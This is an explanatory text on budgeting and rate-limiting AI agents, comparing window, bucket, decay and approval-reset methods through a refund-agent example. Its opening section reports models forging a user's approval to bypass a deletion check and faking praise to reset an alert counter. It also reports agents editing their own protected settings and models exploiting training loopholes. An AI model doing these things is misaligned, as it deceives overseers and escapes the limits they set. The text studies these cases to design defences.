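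Two cases in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are closer to a cumulative budget. In one, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 got past it by supplying a quotation that began "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. In the other, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered, but it reset the count to zero after claiming that a person with a made-up name had praised it. Anthropic found cases like the first in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored and cases like the second in fewer than 0.001%. But at a rate of 0.001%, an agent that makes a million calls a day could do this up to ten times a day. Operators should therefore never let an agent keep its own count or report its own approvals.

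Agents also widen their limits because users ask for something that requires it. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied software that gives an agent a tool for editing its own settings. They chose six settings that limit the agent, such as where it may write files and who may send it messages. Of the 18 test requests, six described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, six named the change, and six were controls that asked for changes the agent was allowed to make. They ran each request six times on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and counted how often the model saved a change to a protected setting.

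| Defence | Request describes a goal | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions forbid changing the named settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instructions forbid the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| The tool refuses the change | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each written prohibition worked only on requests that used its vocabulary, and using both together still let 4 of 36 changes through. When the tool itself refused protected changes, none of 167 was saved in any run on the two main models, although the models attempted a protected change in 65 cases. Without those attempts, the result would not show that the refusals worked.

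Hossain and Mahmud describe these cases as compliance rather than initiative, since every change made in response to a goal did what the user had literally asked. None of the six settings was a spending ceiling, and there were only six requests of each type, so the rates may not carry over to budgets. The defence covers only the one tool, and an agent with a shell can edit the settings file directly, so the ceiling and the running total should be on a machine that the agent can't write to.

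It can be useful to let an agent set limits that only divide up a total somebody else has fixed. *Organon* (2026) describes a research agent that revises its own methods while it searches for better solutions. On one geometry problem, its best result hadn't improved for 35 attempts. Progress resumed after the agent started basing each follow-up attempt's computing allowance on the allowance of the attempt it built on. The timing doesn't prove that this helped, but the agent couldn't have tried it if each attempt had a fixed limit.

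### Agents that can see their limit

Showing an agent its remaining budget doesn't always change what it does. According to *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. It stopped as soon as it had a plausible answer. Agents designed to account for the remaining budget adapted their search strategy to it.

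Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked agents to estimate at each step how much more budget they would need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35 between an agent's strength and how well it judged its budget. Stopping early on these warnings saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in runs that failed.

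Training seems to make agents optimise the metered number. The models that Lamb and colleagues trained under a step limit learned to pack more requests into each step. *R³-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents divide one budget among several problems, avoids this by charging for each executed action instead of each turn. It shows agents their balance, and routine file operations stay free after the budget runs out so that an agent can still hand in its answers. The refund company could likewise let an agent with no budget left write a summary for the employee who takes over. Any free action should be too weak to do the work that the budget is meant to limit.

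### Four remedies and their limits

An operator can measure how much of an agent's activity the meters cover by running the agent in a copy of the operator's systems, recording its activity with separate instruments, and comparing the two records. If the cloud bill for a test day is $400 and the metered calls account for $280, the meters cover 70% of the cost, and the operator can look for the missing $120. But this finds only what the other instruments record, and a weak agent may miss gaps that a stronger one will find. Anthropic had used older models to test its training environments for loopholes, and newer models found loopholes that the older ones had missed. It later judged that around half of its environments for training computer use either rewarded exploiting loopholes or made it possible.

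Zhu and Wang's design counts effects instead of calls, so a bulk script uses more of the budget than a single edit. This works only where software can observe the effect. It would miss the five minutes a customer spends on a confirmation email, for example, because no database records that time.

A second unit can discourage the gaming that the first encourages. For the 300 addresses, the company could allow 100 calls with at most 30 records in each. The single script breaks the second rule and editing one record at a time breaks the first, so the agent would use batches of 30, which takes 20 calls. For refunds, the company could pair the dollar ceiling with a cap on the number of refusals that customers successfully appeal, since an agent can stay under the ceiling by wrongly refusing people. Every pair still leaves something unmeasured. For example, the agent could meet both rules for addresses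 and put the wrong phone number on every record. Each added ceiling can also stop valid work.

Finally, the company can vary what it audits. If an employee checks ten random tickets out of 200 each day and the agent mishandles 20 of the 200, the chance of catching at least one is about 66% on the first day and 88% by the second. The employee could check refunds one day, saved notes the next and the tone of emails after that, which would also reveal harms that nobody measures. If the agent mishandles only one ticket, the daily chance of finding it is 5%, so random checks are unlikely to catch rare disasters.

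Audits, like licence points, do little to deter an agent, so they help only if someone fixes the causes of the problems they find. Training the agent on the audit results may backfire. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect, and suggests fixing the loophole instead.

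## Fixed windows, sliding windows and buckets

The refund company also has to decide which 24 hours its $1,000 ceiling covers. Network engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, when they needed to cap how much traffic each sender could put on a shared line, and software that meters agents mostly uses their methods. In each method, the gateway stores some information about past actions, updates it when a request arrives, and checks whether the new action fits within the limit. The methods differ in how much they let through in the worst case and in how many valid refunds they delay.

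### Fixed window counter

The gateway stores the total paid in the current window and the window's start time. If a request arrives after the window has ended, the gateway starts a new window and sets the total to zero. It then pays the refund and adds it to the total if the new total would be at most $1,000.

With a $1,000 limit on each midnight-to-midnight window, the agent can pay $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01. It can pay at most $2,000 in any 24 hours, because 24 hours can overlap at most two windows. Seven days can overlap eight windows, so the agent can pay up to $8,000 in a week.

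Some software starts the window at the first request instead. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to a rate-limiting library called limits, gives the example of a one-minute window that opens with a request at 00:00:45 and closes at 00:01:45. This moves the boundary but doesn't remove it, so the refund agent could pay $50 at 9:00 on Monday, $950 at 8:59 on Tuesday and $1,000 at 9:01, which is $1,950 in two minutes.

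The guide recommends adding a limit with a shorter window. If the company also capped refunds at $200 an hour, the agent could still pay $2,000 around midnight, but it would need about eight hours, which would give an employee a fair chance of noticing.

### Sliding window log

Here the gateway stores the time and amount of every refund paid in the last 24 hours. When a request arrives, the gateway deletes entries that are at least 24 hours old, adds the new refund to the sum of the rest, and pays it if the total is at most $1,000.

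No 24-hour period can then contain more than $1,000 in refunds. When the gateway tested the last refund in any such period, it added that refund to all those from the preceding 24 hours, which include every other refund in the period, and the total was at most $1,000.

If every action counts as one, the gateway can enforce a ceiling of 20 actions a day without adding anything up. It looks up the 20th most recent action and allows a new one if that action is at least 24 hours old or doesn't exist. This doesn't work for refunds because their amounts differ.

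The log grows with the number of actions. At 16 bytes per entry, 20 refunds take 320 bytes, and even the accounting agent's 15,000 calls would take only 240 kilobytes. Storage and reading time become a problem at a much larger scale, as Frank (2025) describes in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*. Let's Encrypt provides free certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. It issues over 340,000 an hour and used to enforce its limits by counting recent rows in a database. By 2023 these counts were endangering the database's reliability.

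### Approximate sliding window counter

This method estimates the rolling total from the current fixed window's total, *c*, and the previous window's total, *p*. Let *x* be the fraction of the current window that has passed. The estimate assumes that the previous window's refunds were spread evenly, so it counts only the share that would still lie within the last 24 hours, which is 1 − *x*. The gateway pays a refund of size *a* if *c* + *p*(1 − *x*) + *a* ≤ *C*.

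In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats explains how Cloudflare, which relays and protects web traffic, uses this method. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a visitor made 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, so one more request would exceed the limit.

The approximation prevents the burst around midnight, but it can still let through almost twice the ceiling over a full day. Suppose the agent pays nothing on Sunday and $1,000 at 23:59 on Monday. When a fraction *x* of Tuesday has passed, the gateway still counts $1,000 × (1 − *x*) from Monday, so the agent can have paid up to $1,000 × *x* since midnight. This limit is about $1 at 00:02, $500 at noon and nearly $1,000 at 23:58. The 24 hours from 23:59 on Monday can therefore contain almost $2,000 in payments. In general,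 a period that lasts a fraction *f* of a window can contain up to (1 + *f*) times the ceiling.

The counter's errors at Cloudflare were small. Over 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, it wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of requests, and its estimates differed from the true rate by 6% on average. It failed to block three sources that were over the limit, each by less than 15%, and blocked none that were under it.

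Those figures probably don't apply to a refund agent. Most web visitors are far below their limit, so a 6% error seldom changes a decision, whereas an agent may work close to its limit every day. Refunds also follow office hours. If the agent pays out its full $1,000 limit between 9:00 and 17:00 on Monday, the estimate at 9:00 on Tuesday has fallen to $625, although all of Monday's refunds are less than 24 hours old. The agent could then immediately pay another $375, for a total of $1,375 in 24 hours. By 18:00 on Tuesday the estimate is too high, because it still includes $250 of Monday's refunds when all of them are more than 24 hours old. The gateway may then refuse a refund that is within the limit.

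### Token bucket

A token bucket holds credits, each of which lets the agent refund one dollar. (Networking texts call the credits tokens.) The operator sets the size of the bucket, *B*, and the rate at which it refills, *r*. The gateway stores the number of credits and the time when it last updated that number. For each request, it does the following:

1. It adds *r* times the time since the last update, but never fills the bucket above *B*.
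2. If the bucket holds at least as many credits as the refund needs, it removes them and pays the refund.
3. If not, it refuses the refund and leaves the credits in the bucket.

In any period of length *W*, the agent can spend at most *B* + *rW*, because the bucket holds at most *B* at the start and at most *rW* flows in. With a $200 bucket that refills at $800 a day, the agent can spend at most $1,000 in any 24-hour period and about $233 in any hour.

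If the company implements "$1,000 a day" as a bucket that holds $1,000 and refills at $1,000 a day, the agent can pay out $2,000 in 24 hours, as much as with a fixed window. To keep the total within $1,000 in any 24 hours, the bucket's size and daily refill have to add up to $1,000. The size also has to be at least $50, or the agent could never pay a full refund. A larger bucket lets the agent handle a busy hour but lowers the amount it can pay per day in the long run.

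*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, applies two buckets to the same traffic, one for short bursts and one for the long-run average. The refund company could enforce the $4,000 weekly ceiling that catches slow losses by adding a second bucket that holds $1,200 and refills at $400 a day. This bucket would let through at most $1,200 + 7 × $400 = $4,000 in any seven days. A refund would need enough credits in both buckets.

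Gradual refill also shortens the wait after a burst. At Let's Encrypt, users could exhaust a week's allowance in moments by repeating the same request, and then couldn't get a certificate for days. Frank reports that when the developers made one of the limits refill gradually, the wait fell to about 1.4 days. If a faulty script makes the refund agent pay out its whole allowance by 9:05, a sliding window log blocks every automatic refund until the next morning. A bucket that refills at $800 a day has room for another $50 refund after 90 minutes, although the script could spend that too if it is still faulty.

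### Leaky bucket

Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two different methods. One of them, the meter, is a token bucket that tracks the budget used instead of the budget left. Its level starts at zero, rises by the size of each refund and drains at rate *r* until it is empty. The gateway pays a refund if the level plus the refund is at most *B*.

A token bucket that starts full and a meter that starts empty allow the same refunds. At the start, the credits equal *B* minus the level. As time passes, the credits rise by *r* per unit of time up to *B*, and the level falls at the same rate down to zero, so the relation still holds. Each refund paid lowers the credits and raises the level by the same amount, which also preserves it. The token bucket allows a refund if it is no larger than the credits, which is equivalent to the meter's test that the level plus the refund is no larger than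 *B*. The bound of *B* + *rW* therefore applies to the meter too.

These methods also never refuse a refund unnecessarily, given *B* and *r*. The meter's level equals the largest amount by which refunds since any earlier moment have exceeded *r* times the elapsed time, so the gateway refuses a refund only if paying it would break the bound for some period ending at that moment.

In the queue version, refund requests wait in line. The gateway stores them, along with the time at which it may pay the next one. After paying a refund of size *a*, it waits *a*/*r* before paying another, and it refuses new requests only if the queue is full. At $800 a day, it waits 90 minutes after a $50 refund. In any period of length *W*, the waits after every refund except the last must fit within the period, so the total paid is at most *rW* plus the largest single refund. With refunds of up to $50, that is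 $850 in 24 hours.

### Generic cell rate algorithm

The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) comes from telecommunications networks that sent data in cells of equal size. The gateway stores only one time, the theoretical arrival time, or TAT. The operator sets the normal interval between actions, *T*, and a tolerance, *τ*, for actions that come early. For an action that arrives at time *t*, the rule is:

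- If *t* is earlier than TAT − *τ*, refuse the action and leave the TAT unchanged.
- Otherwise allow it, and set the TAT to *T* after *t* or after the old TAT, whichever is later.

This is a token bucket with a refill of one action every *T* and room for *τ*/*T* + 1 actions. For example, with an interval of one second and a tolerance of two seconds, three actions can pass at the same moment. Any period of length *W* contains at most *W*/*T* + *τ*/*T* + 1 actions, the same bound as the token bucket's.

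The gateway meters dollars by converting each refund into the time the bucket takes to refill by that amount. A $200 bucket that refills at $800 a day takes 90 minutes to refill $50 and six hours to refill completely. The TAT is when the bucket will next be full, and the gateway allows a refund if the new TAT is at most six hours away. If the agent starts with a full bucket and pays four $50 refunds at 9:00, the TAT moves to 15:00. A fifth would move it to 16:30, so the gateway refuses it and can tell the agent to try again at 10:30.

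Let's Encrypt now uses GCRA. When it began tracking users whose requests kept failing, the number of stored times rose from 12.6 million to over 30 million within a week, and Frank reports no noticeable slowdown. Operations on the old database fell by 80%.

### The same refunds under every method

Suppose the company wants to pay out no more than $1,000 in 24 hours. The windows and the log have a ceiling of $1,000, the buckets hold up to $200 and refill at $800 a day, and the queue releases refunds at $800 a day.

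| Method | What the gateway stores | Most in 2 minutes | Most in 24 hours | Most in 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window counter | One total and a start time | $2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Sliding window log | A time and an amount for every recent refund | $1,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Approximate counter | Two totals and a start time | $1,001 | Almost $2,000 | Almost $8,000 |
| Token bucket or leaky bucket meter | One level and a time | $201 | $1,000 | $5,800 |
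| GCRA | One time | $201 | $1,000 | $5,800 |
| Leaky bucket queue | The waiting refunds and a release time | $51 | $850 | $5,650 |

The next table shows what happens to 44 requests for $50 each under each of them, after a Sunday without refunds. It gives the number of requests the gateway refuses in each group. The queue refuses none, so its column shows when the last customer in the group gets the money.

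| Requests | Fixed window | Log | Approximate counter | Token bucket, meter, GCRA | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00, 6 requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Monday 17:30 |
| Monday 23:00, 14 requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Tuesday 18:30 |
| Tuesday 01:00, 10 requests | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Wednesday 09:30 |
| Tuesday 12:00, 8 requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Wednesday 21:30 |
| Tuesday 23:30, 6 requests | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Thursday 06:30 |
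| Total refused | 4 | 12 | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| Most paid in any 24 hours | $1,600 | $1,000 | $1,100 | $450 | $800 |

Among the methods that refuse any requests, the fixed window refuses the fewest, but it allows $1,600 in refunds between 23:00 on Monday and noon on Tuesday. The approximate counter goes $100 over the ceiling because it treats Monday's refunds as spread evenly through the day, when most of them came at 23:00.

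The buckets are strictest here because the requests come in clumps and a $200 bucket covers only four at a time. With a $500 bucket that refills at $500 a day, the gateway would refuse 19 requests instead of 27, and spending in any 24-hour period would still stay within $1,000.

For this agent, the log is the best choice. It enforces the ceiling exactly and needs a few hundred bytes. Cloudflare needed an approximation because it counts requests for millions of websites, and few companies have that many agents. A small bucket is a sensible second limit, because the log alone lets the agent pay $1,000 within two minutes.

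### What model providers and agent platforms use

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, its API uses a token bucket to limit requests and tokens per minute, so capacity refills continuously, but the monthly spending cap is a fixed window. A customer in the lowest standard tier can spend $500 a month, and once they reach that cap, their requests fail until midnight UTC on the first of the next month. That customer could therefore spend $500 on the last day of a month and another $500 the next day.

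Anthropic applies two fixed windows at once to subscribers using Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code. The five-hour window starts at the first message, and the whole allowance returns when it ends. The weekly limit resets at a set time that differs between accounts. OpenAI may also apply a five-hour and a weekly window to its coding agent, Codex, depending on the plan.

OpenAI sets limits per minute and per day for programmers, but its documentation doesn't name an algorithm. According to OpenAI's help pages, a limit of 60 requests a minute may also apply second by second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is low. Failed requests count towards the limit per minute, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request can prolong its wait. This wouldn't happen with a token bucket that leaves the credits unchanged after a refusal.

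Google uses both fixed and sliding windows for its Gemini models. The daily request count resets at midnight Pacific time, while a spending limit covers a rolling ten minutes. That limit is $10 for customers in the first paid tier, and on its own it would allow $1,440 a day.

Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast usage may grow. Anthropic lets a customer go one step above its highest recent usage per minute. OpenAI advises customers with heavy traffic to increase it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The refund company could do something similar, because an agent that usually pays $30 an hour and suddenly pays $300 is worth checking even if the day's total is still under the ceiling.

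Gateways let the operator choose the type of window, and Cloudflare's gateway for AI models offers fixed and sliding ones. In Cloudflare's example, the limit is ten requests per ten minutes, and ten requests arrive at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11. A fixed window allows all twenty, but a sliding window does not. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes dollar budgets that use either type of window and can apply to each agent separately. The gateway records a request's cost only after the request finishes, so many simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the budget. Kong's gateway uses a sliding window by default, which it calculates partly from earlier counts, according to Kong's *Rate limiting window types*.

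These limits apply to requests, tokens or the cost of using a model. None of them counts refunds, so the company has to add a refund meter to its own gateway.

### Why refusing an action differs from dropping a packet

When a packet, a small unit of data, exceeds the limit, a network device can delay it, drop it, or send it on marked as lower priority, as *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains. Dropping is usually harmless because common network protocols notice the loss and send the packet again. But an agent's action is often one step in a sequence, and refusing it can leave the rest in a bad state.

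Suppose a customer returns a damaged lamp, and the agent has to cancel the order, pay the refund and email a confirmation. If the gateway refuses the refund after the cancellation, the customer has neither the lamp nor the money, and the confirmation might go out anyway. The company can reduce this risk by having the agent request the refund first, since that is the step a budget can block, or by having the gateway check before the agent begins that the budgets cover every step. If the gateway refuses a step partway through, an employee should get the whole ticket with a list of what the agent has already done.

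Delaying an action can also cause trouble. In the example with 44 requests, the last customer in the queue waits 31 hours. By then an employee may have paid the refund by hand, or the customer may have got the money back through their bank. The gateway should therefore check that a refund is still due before releasing it. Circumstances can also change while an agent is paused because its allowance has run out. According to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained*, recent versions of Claude Code can keep the session open and continue the interrupted task shortly after the reset. If other people have edited the same files during the pause, the agent needs to read them again first.

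Sending an action again is riskier than sending a packet again. Packets usually carry a sequence number, so the receiver can discard a duplicate. If the payment system pays a refund but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice, unless each refund has a unique identifier that the payment system checks. OpenAI warns programmers about a similar problem with model responses that arrive piece by piece. If an error interrupts a response after a program has used part of it, the program shouldn't repeat the request automatically, because an agent might already have acted on that part.

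Retries can also multiply. If the agent tries each call three times and the software library underneath it also tries three times, a call that keeps being refused is sent nine times. OpenAI recommends turning off retries in one of the two and limiting both the number of attempts and the total time.

Marking works for agents if an employee can still reverse the action. The gateway could let an address change past the ceiling and list it for review the same day. Marked actions don't count against any limit, though, so the company would need a separate cap on them. Marking would defeat the ceiling for refunds, because the money has already gone out when the employee sees the list.

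The bucket's location also matters. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* recommends dropping packets only where they enter the network, because later congestion can bunch up packets that the sender spaced properly. Suppose the refund agent requests one $50 refund every 90 minutes and the payment system is down for nine hours. Six refunds totaling $300 then arrive at once. A $200 bucket at the payment system would refuse two of them, while the same bucket at the agent's gateway would have approved each one when the agent requested it.

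## Decay, resets and other ways capacity comes back

When the refund agent has paid out its $1,000, the next customer has to wait until some of that capacity returns. A reset at a set hour, the expiry of each charge or gradual decay can restore it over time. A person can also restore it by checking or reversing earlier actions, or by approving a new allowance. Some budgets never refill. The refill rule affects both how long the customer waits and when it is advantageous to act.

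### Resets by the clock and expiring charges

Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* (2026) describes a gateway that caps what each agent spends on AI models. The gateway resets spending to zero at midnight UTC every day, every Monday or on the first of the month, and an agent that reaches its limit gets an error until the next reset. A fixed window like this lets an agent spend one full budget just before the reset and another just after. In California, midnight UTC is 4 p.m. in winter, so on workdays this would happen while employees are at their desks.

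Any allowance left at a reset disappears, which gives people a reason to spend it just before. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that IT projects bought then got lower quality ratings. An agent has no stake of its own in unused budget, but the people who deal with it do. An employee with $300 of goodwill credit left on the last day of the month may tell the agent to hand it out, and a customer who learns that automatic refunds start again at midnight will ask for one just after.

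*AESP* combines a monthly limit that follows the calendar with rolling daily and weekly limits, so spending around the end of a month can never exceed one week's limit in seven days. It also lets owners restrict agents to certain hours, but an attacker who controls the agent can queue payments for the minute those hours begin and spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds.

If each refund stops counting after 24 hours, as in a sliding window log, the agent gains nothing by rushing to issue refunds before a particular time of day. Capacity returns in the same pattern as the agent used it, so an agent that spread its refunds over the day can issue another every hour or so.

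### Exponential decay

Under exponential decay, charges shrink over time but never reach zero. The gateway stores a score and the time of its last update. When a refund request arrives, the gateway reduces the score according to the time elapsed, adds the refund amount, and pays the refund if the total is at most the ceiling *C*. With a half-life of 24 hours, a $50 refund counts as $25 a day later and $12.50 the day after that.

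The decay rate λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life, so a half-life of 24 hours gives 0.693 per day. The most the agent can pay out in any period of length *T* follows in four steps:

1. The refunds paid during the period equal the rise in the score from start to end, plus whatever decay removed in between.
2. The score can rise by at most *C*, because it starts no lower than zero and ends no higher than the ceiling.
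3. Decay removes λ times the current score per unit of time. The score never exceeds *C*, so decay removes at most λ*CT*.
4. The total is therefore at most *C* + λ*CT* = *C*(1 + λ*T*).

To stay within $1,000 in any 24 hours, the company needs *C* × 1.693 ≤ $1,000, which gives a ceiling of about $590. The agent reaches the $1,000 limit by paying $590 at once and then paying refunds as fast as the score decays, which is λ*C*, or about $409 a day. The $200 bucket that refills at $800 a day gives the same guarantee and lets the agent pay almost twice as much in refunds in the long run.

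A shorter half-life narrows the gap. Each row below keeps the total within $1,000 in any 24 hours.

| Half-life | Ceiling | Steady allowance per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $265 | $735 |
| 24 hours | $590 | $409 |
| 7 days | $910 | $90 |

Decay is a poor choice for refunds at any half-life. A leaky bucket meter that holds $590 and drains at $409 a day has the same worst case as the decaying score and accepts every refund the score accepts. This is because the bucket drains at a constant rate until it is empty, while decay slows as the score falls. Under decay, an agent that uses up its $590 at 9:00 on Monday has $295 available on Tuesday morning and $443 on Wednesday morning. With the bucket, it would have $409 available on Tuesday morning and the full $590 before Wednesday.

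Decay suits suspicion scores better than it suits spending budgets. If the gateway counts an agent's failed attempts to reach forbidden tools, an attempt from last week should matter less than one from this morning, but it doesn't stop mattering at any particular hour.

### Capacity that returns after a check

The company could apply the $1,000 ceiling only to refunds that no employee has checked yet. Each refund that an employee confirms comes off the total. If employees confirm $2,500 in refunds a day, the agent can pay about $2,500 a day, and the money at risk never exceeds $1,000.

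Refunds that turn out to be wrong should stay on the total. An agent that gets one refund in five wrong would then reach the $1,000 ceiling after paying about $5,000, and an agent that gets one in 50 wrong would reach it after about $50,000. The ceiling thus limits the sum of the bad refunds and lets a more reliable agent pay out more before it stops.

This rule rewards hasty checking, because an employee with impatient customers waiting can free capacity by confirming refunds without reading them. Over a weekend when nobody checks, the agent uses up its capacity and gets none back.

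Reversing an action can also free capacity, as under the net ceiling on customer records. *AESP* is stricter with payments. It frees the amount set aside for a payment if signing fails, but once the signed payment has left the software, the amount keeps counting toward the total, because the agent could still send the payment.

### Reset by a person's approval

European card payments have used approval-based resets for years. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank must normally authenticate the customer with at least two independent elements, such as a card and a PIN. It may skip this for small payments until their running total or number reaches a limit.

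| Type of payment | Most per payment | Limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop (Article 11) | €50 | €150 in earlier payments, or five payments in a row |
| Remote, such as online (Article 16) | €30 | €100 in earlier payments, or five payments in a row |

The bank needs to apply only one of the two limits, and its choice affects what a thief can do with a stolen card. A bank that counts payments allows five of €50, or €250 in total. A bank that adds up amounts checks only the earlier payments, so after three of €50 it can still allow a fourth, for €200 in total, but it would also allow well over a hundred payments of €1.

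These limits don't reset with time, so a customer who has made five contactless payments will need the PIN for the next one whether it comes an hour or a year later. Entering the PIN for an ordinary purchase also clears the counter, although the customer hasn't checked the earlier payments. This makes sense as protection against theft, because the PIN is good evidence that the owner has the card.

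The refund company faces a different risk because its agent, though the right one, may still make mistakes. An employee who approves one $60 refund has learned nothing about the 20 before it, so that approval shouldn't reset the total. The employee should see the list of refunds and approve a reset separately. That approval could follow the EU regulation's rules for authentication codes, which work only once and become invalid if the amount or the payee changes. For a batch of online payments, the code has to match the total and the named payees. Such an approval would be hard for an agent to reuse or forge, unlike the approvals that Anthropic's models occasionally made up.

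If each approval resets the budget, anyone who can wear down the approver can get more of it. *AESP* gives the example of 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves 36 seconds for each. It acknowledges that its own system doesn't limit the rate of requests, but approvals there don't act as resets, because a payment that a person approves still counts towards the daily, weekly and monthly totals. Raising a limit requires a separate confirmation by fingerprint or face. A company that wants resets could cap them. With at most three per calendar day, the refund agent could pay out no more than $4,000 that day.

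Britain recently dropped its counters for contactless payments. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), deleted limits of £100 per payment and either £300 or five payments in a row in an order titled *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025). Since 19 March 2026, banks may skip authentication for any contactless payment they identify as low-risk. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), firms decide whether and when to change their limits, and the regulator wants them to consider letting customers set their own. Remote payments keep limits of £25 each and either £85 or five in a row (FCA, *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, 2021).

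In the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the British government commits to revoking its authentication regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible rules, and asks how rules on authentication and consent should change for payments by AI agents. In the EU, the Council adopted its position on a new payment services regulation on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to vote on it, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). New technical standards will then replace the 2018 ones and adjust the exemptions, possibly with different thresholds for consumers and businesses, according to *PSD3 and PSR*, a guide by the law firm A&L Goodbody. The EU limits in the table remain until the new standards replace them.

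### Payment mandates and wallet allowances

People who let agents shop for them face the same choice of rule. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open standard that Google announced in 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. A user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy, and need not be present when the agent buys it. For example, a user might instruct the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

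Such a budget never refills, which suits a job with an end. An agent with a daily ceiling of $1,000 can spend $365,000 a year, but one with a single $5,000 budget for refunds on a faulty lamp can spend only $5,000, however long it runs. The drawback is that someone has to grant a new budget if the job turns out to be bigger than expected. Without a deadline, an agent short of budget also does best to save it for the most valuable purchases, so small, urgent ones may have to wait.

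Mandates can also cover repeated payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification defines the budget as a limit on the total amount. The budget is meant to be used with a payment frequency, from daily to annual, and an optional maximum number of payments. The frequency spaces out the payments but does not refill the budget. With a budget of $300 and a monthly frequency, an agent could pay $25 a month for a year, or $300 in the first month and nothing afterwards.

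A payment passes AP2's frequency test if enough time has gone by since the previous one and "current occurrences" is no higher than the maximum. Programmers have to decide whether "current occurrences" includes the payment being tested. If it doesn't, a maximum of 12 allows 13 payments, much as the EU's €150 limit allows €200.

The standard allowance for tokens on Ethereum lets another program withdraw up to a fixed amount, and the allowance isn't replenished until the owner sets a new one. Some digital currency wallets can also grant a streaming allowance, which grows by a fixed amount every second.

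| Allowance | When capacity returns | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 budget, standard Ethereum allowance | Never, unless the owner grants more | Stays available |
| *AESP* daily and weekly limits | When each payment is 24 hours or seven days old | Doesn't build up |
| *AESP* monthly limit, Redpanda budgets | At the start of the next calendar period | Disappears |
| Streaming allowance | Every second | Builds up |

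### Carry-over and automatic top-up

A streaming allowance of $800 a day is like the refund agent's bucket with no size limit. After 30 idle days, an agent could pay out $24,000 in a minute. Carrying unused capacity over from one day to the next has the same effect. It removes the reason to rush before a reset, but it rewards hoarding, and an attacker who gains control of a little-used agent can spend everything it has saved. If the company capped the carry-over at, say, $200, the agent could pay at most $1,200 in one day and $2,200 over two consecutive days.

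Automatic top-up removes the ceiling altogether. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) retells a Fortune report about Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio. Jenkins had given an agent a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran dry, and the agent spent about $1,000 over a weekend. The loss was small, and Jenkins considers the occasional surprise worth the gain in efficiency. But the $1,000 setting fixed only the size of each charge and did not limit how many there could be. At the accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour, such a wallet would refill every 72 seconds.

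A top-up is safe only if there is also a second spending limit that doesn't refill automatically. If a wallet starts the month with $1,000 and can be recharged twice by $1,000 each time, the agent can spend at most $3,000 that month, and each recharge can alert an employee.

### Changing a limit in mid-period

An operator who raises a limit partway through the day has to decide whether earlier spending counts toward the new limit. Suppose an agent has spent $900 of its $1,000 daily limit and the operator raises the limit to $1,500. If the $900 counts, the agent has $600 left. If the count restarts, the agent has $1,500 left and can spend a total of $2,400 that day.

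Redpanda still counts earlier spending after an operator edits a limit, gives one agent its own limit in place of the default, or deletes and recreates that agent's limit. But if the operator hasn't set a default budget, a new limit starts a new count, so anyone who can delete and recreate the limit could give the agent a fresh allowance at any time.

The payments company Dakota lets operators amend an agent's mandate but not the length of its window. Its payment records don't include which window each payment fell in, so changing the length would regroup all past payments. For example, switching from monthly to daily windows would put last week's payments in days that are already over, leaving the agent with an almost full allowance. If an amendment changes how the mandate defines whom the agent may pay, Dakota also requires a ceiling on total spending, including spending from before the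 change.

Lowering a limit can also let a program overspend. If the owner of an Ethereum allowance cuts it from $1,000 to $500, a program that detects the pending change can withdraw the $1,000 first and then the new $500. The token standard therefore advises wallets to set the allowance to zero before setting a new amount, which gives the owner a chance to see what the program has already taken. A gateway avoids this problem if it keeps one running total and compares it with the current limit. If an agent has already issued $900 in refunds, a cut to $500 stops it until enough capacity returns.

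## Matching the window to how long harm lasts

Ideally, a budget would return capacity when the harm from an earlier action ends. A counter that resets at midnight returns it even if nobody has found the morning's mistakes. A better guide is the harm persistence time, which is how long a wrong action keeps doing damage before somebody finds and undoes it or the damage stops by itself.

### Noticing, undoing and what remains

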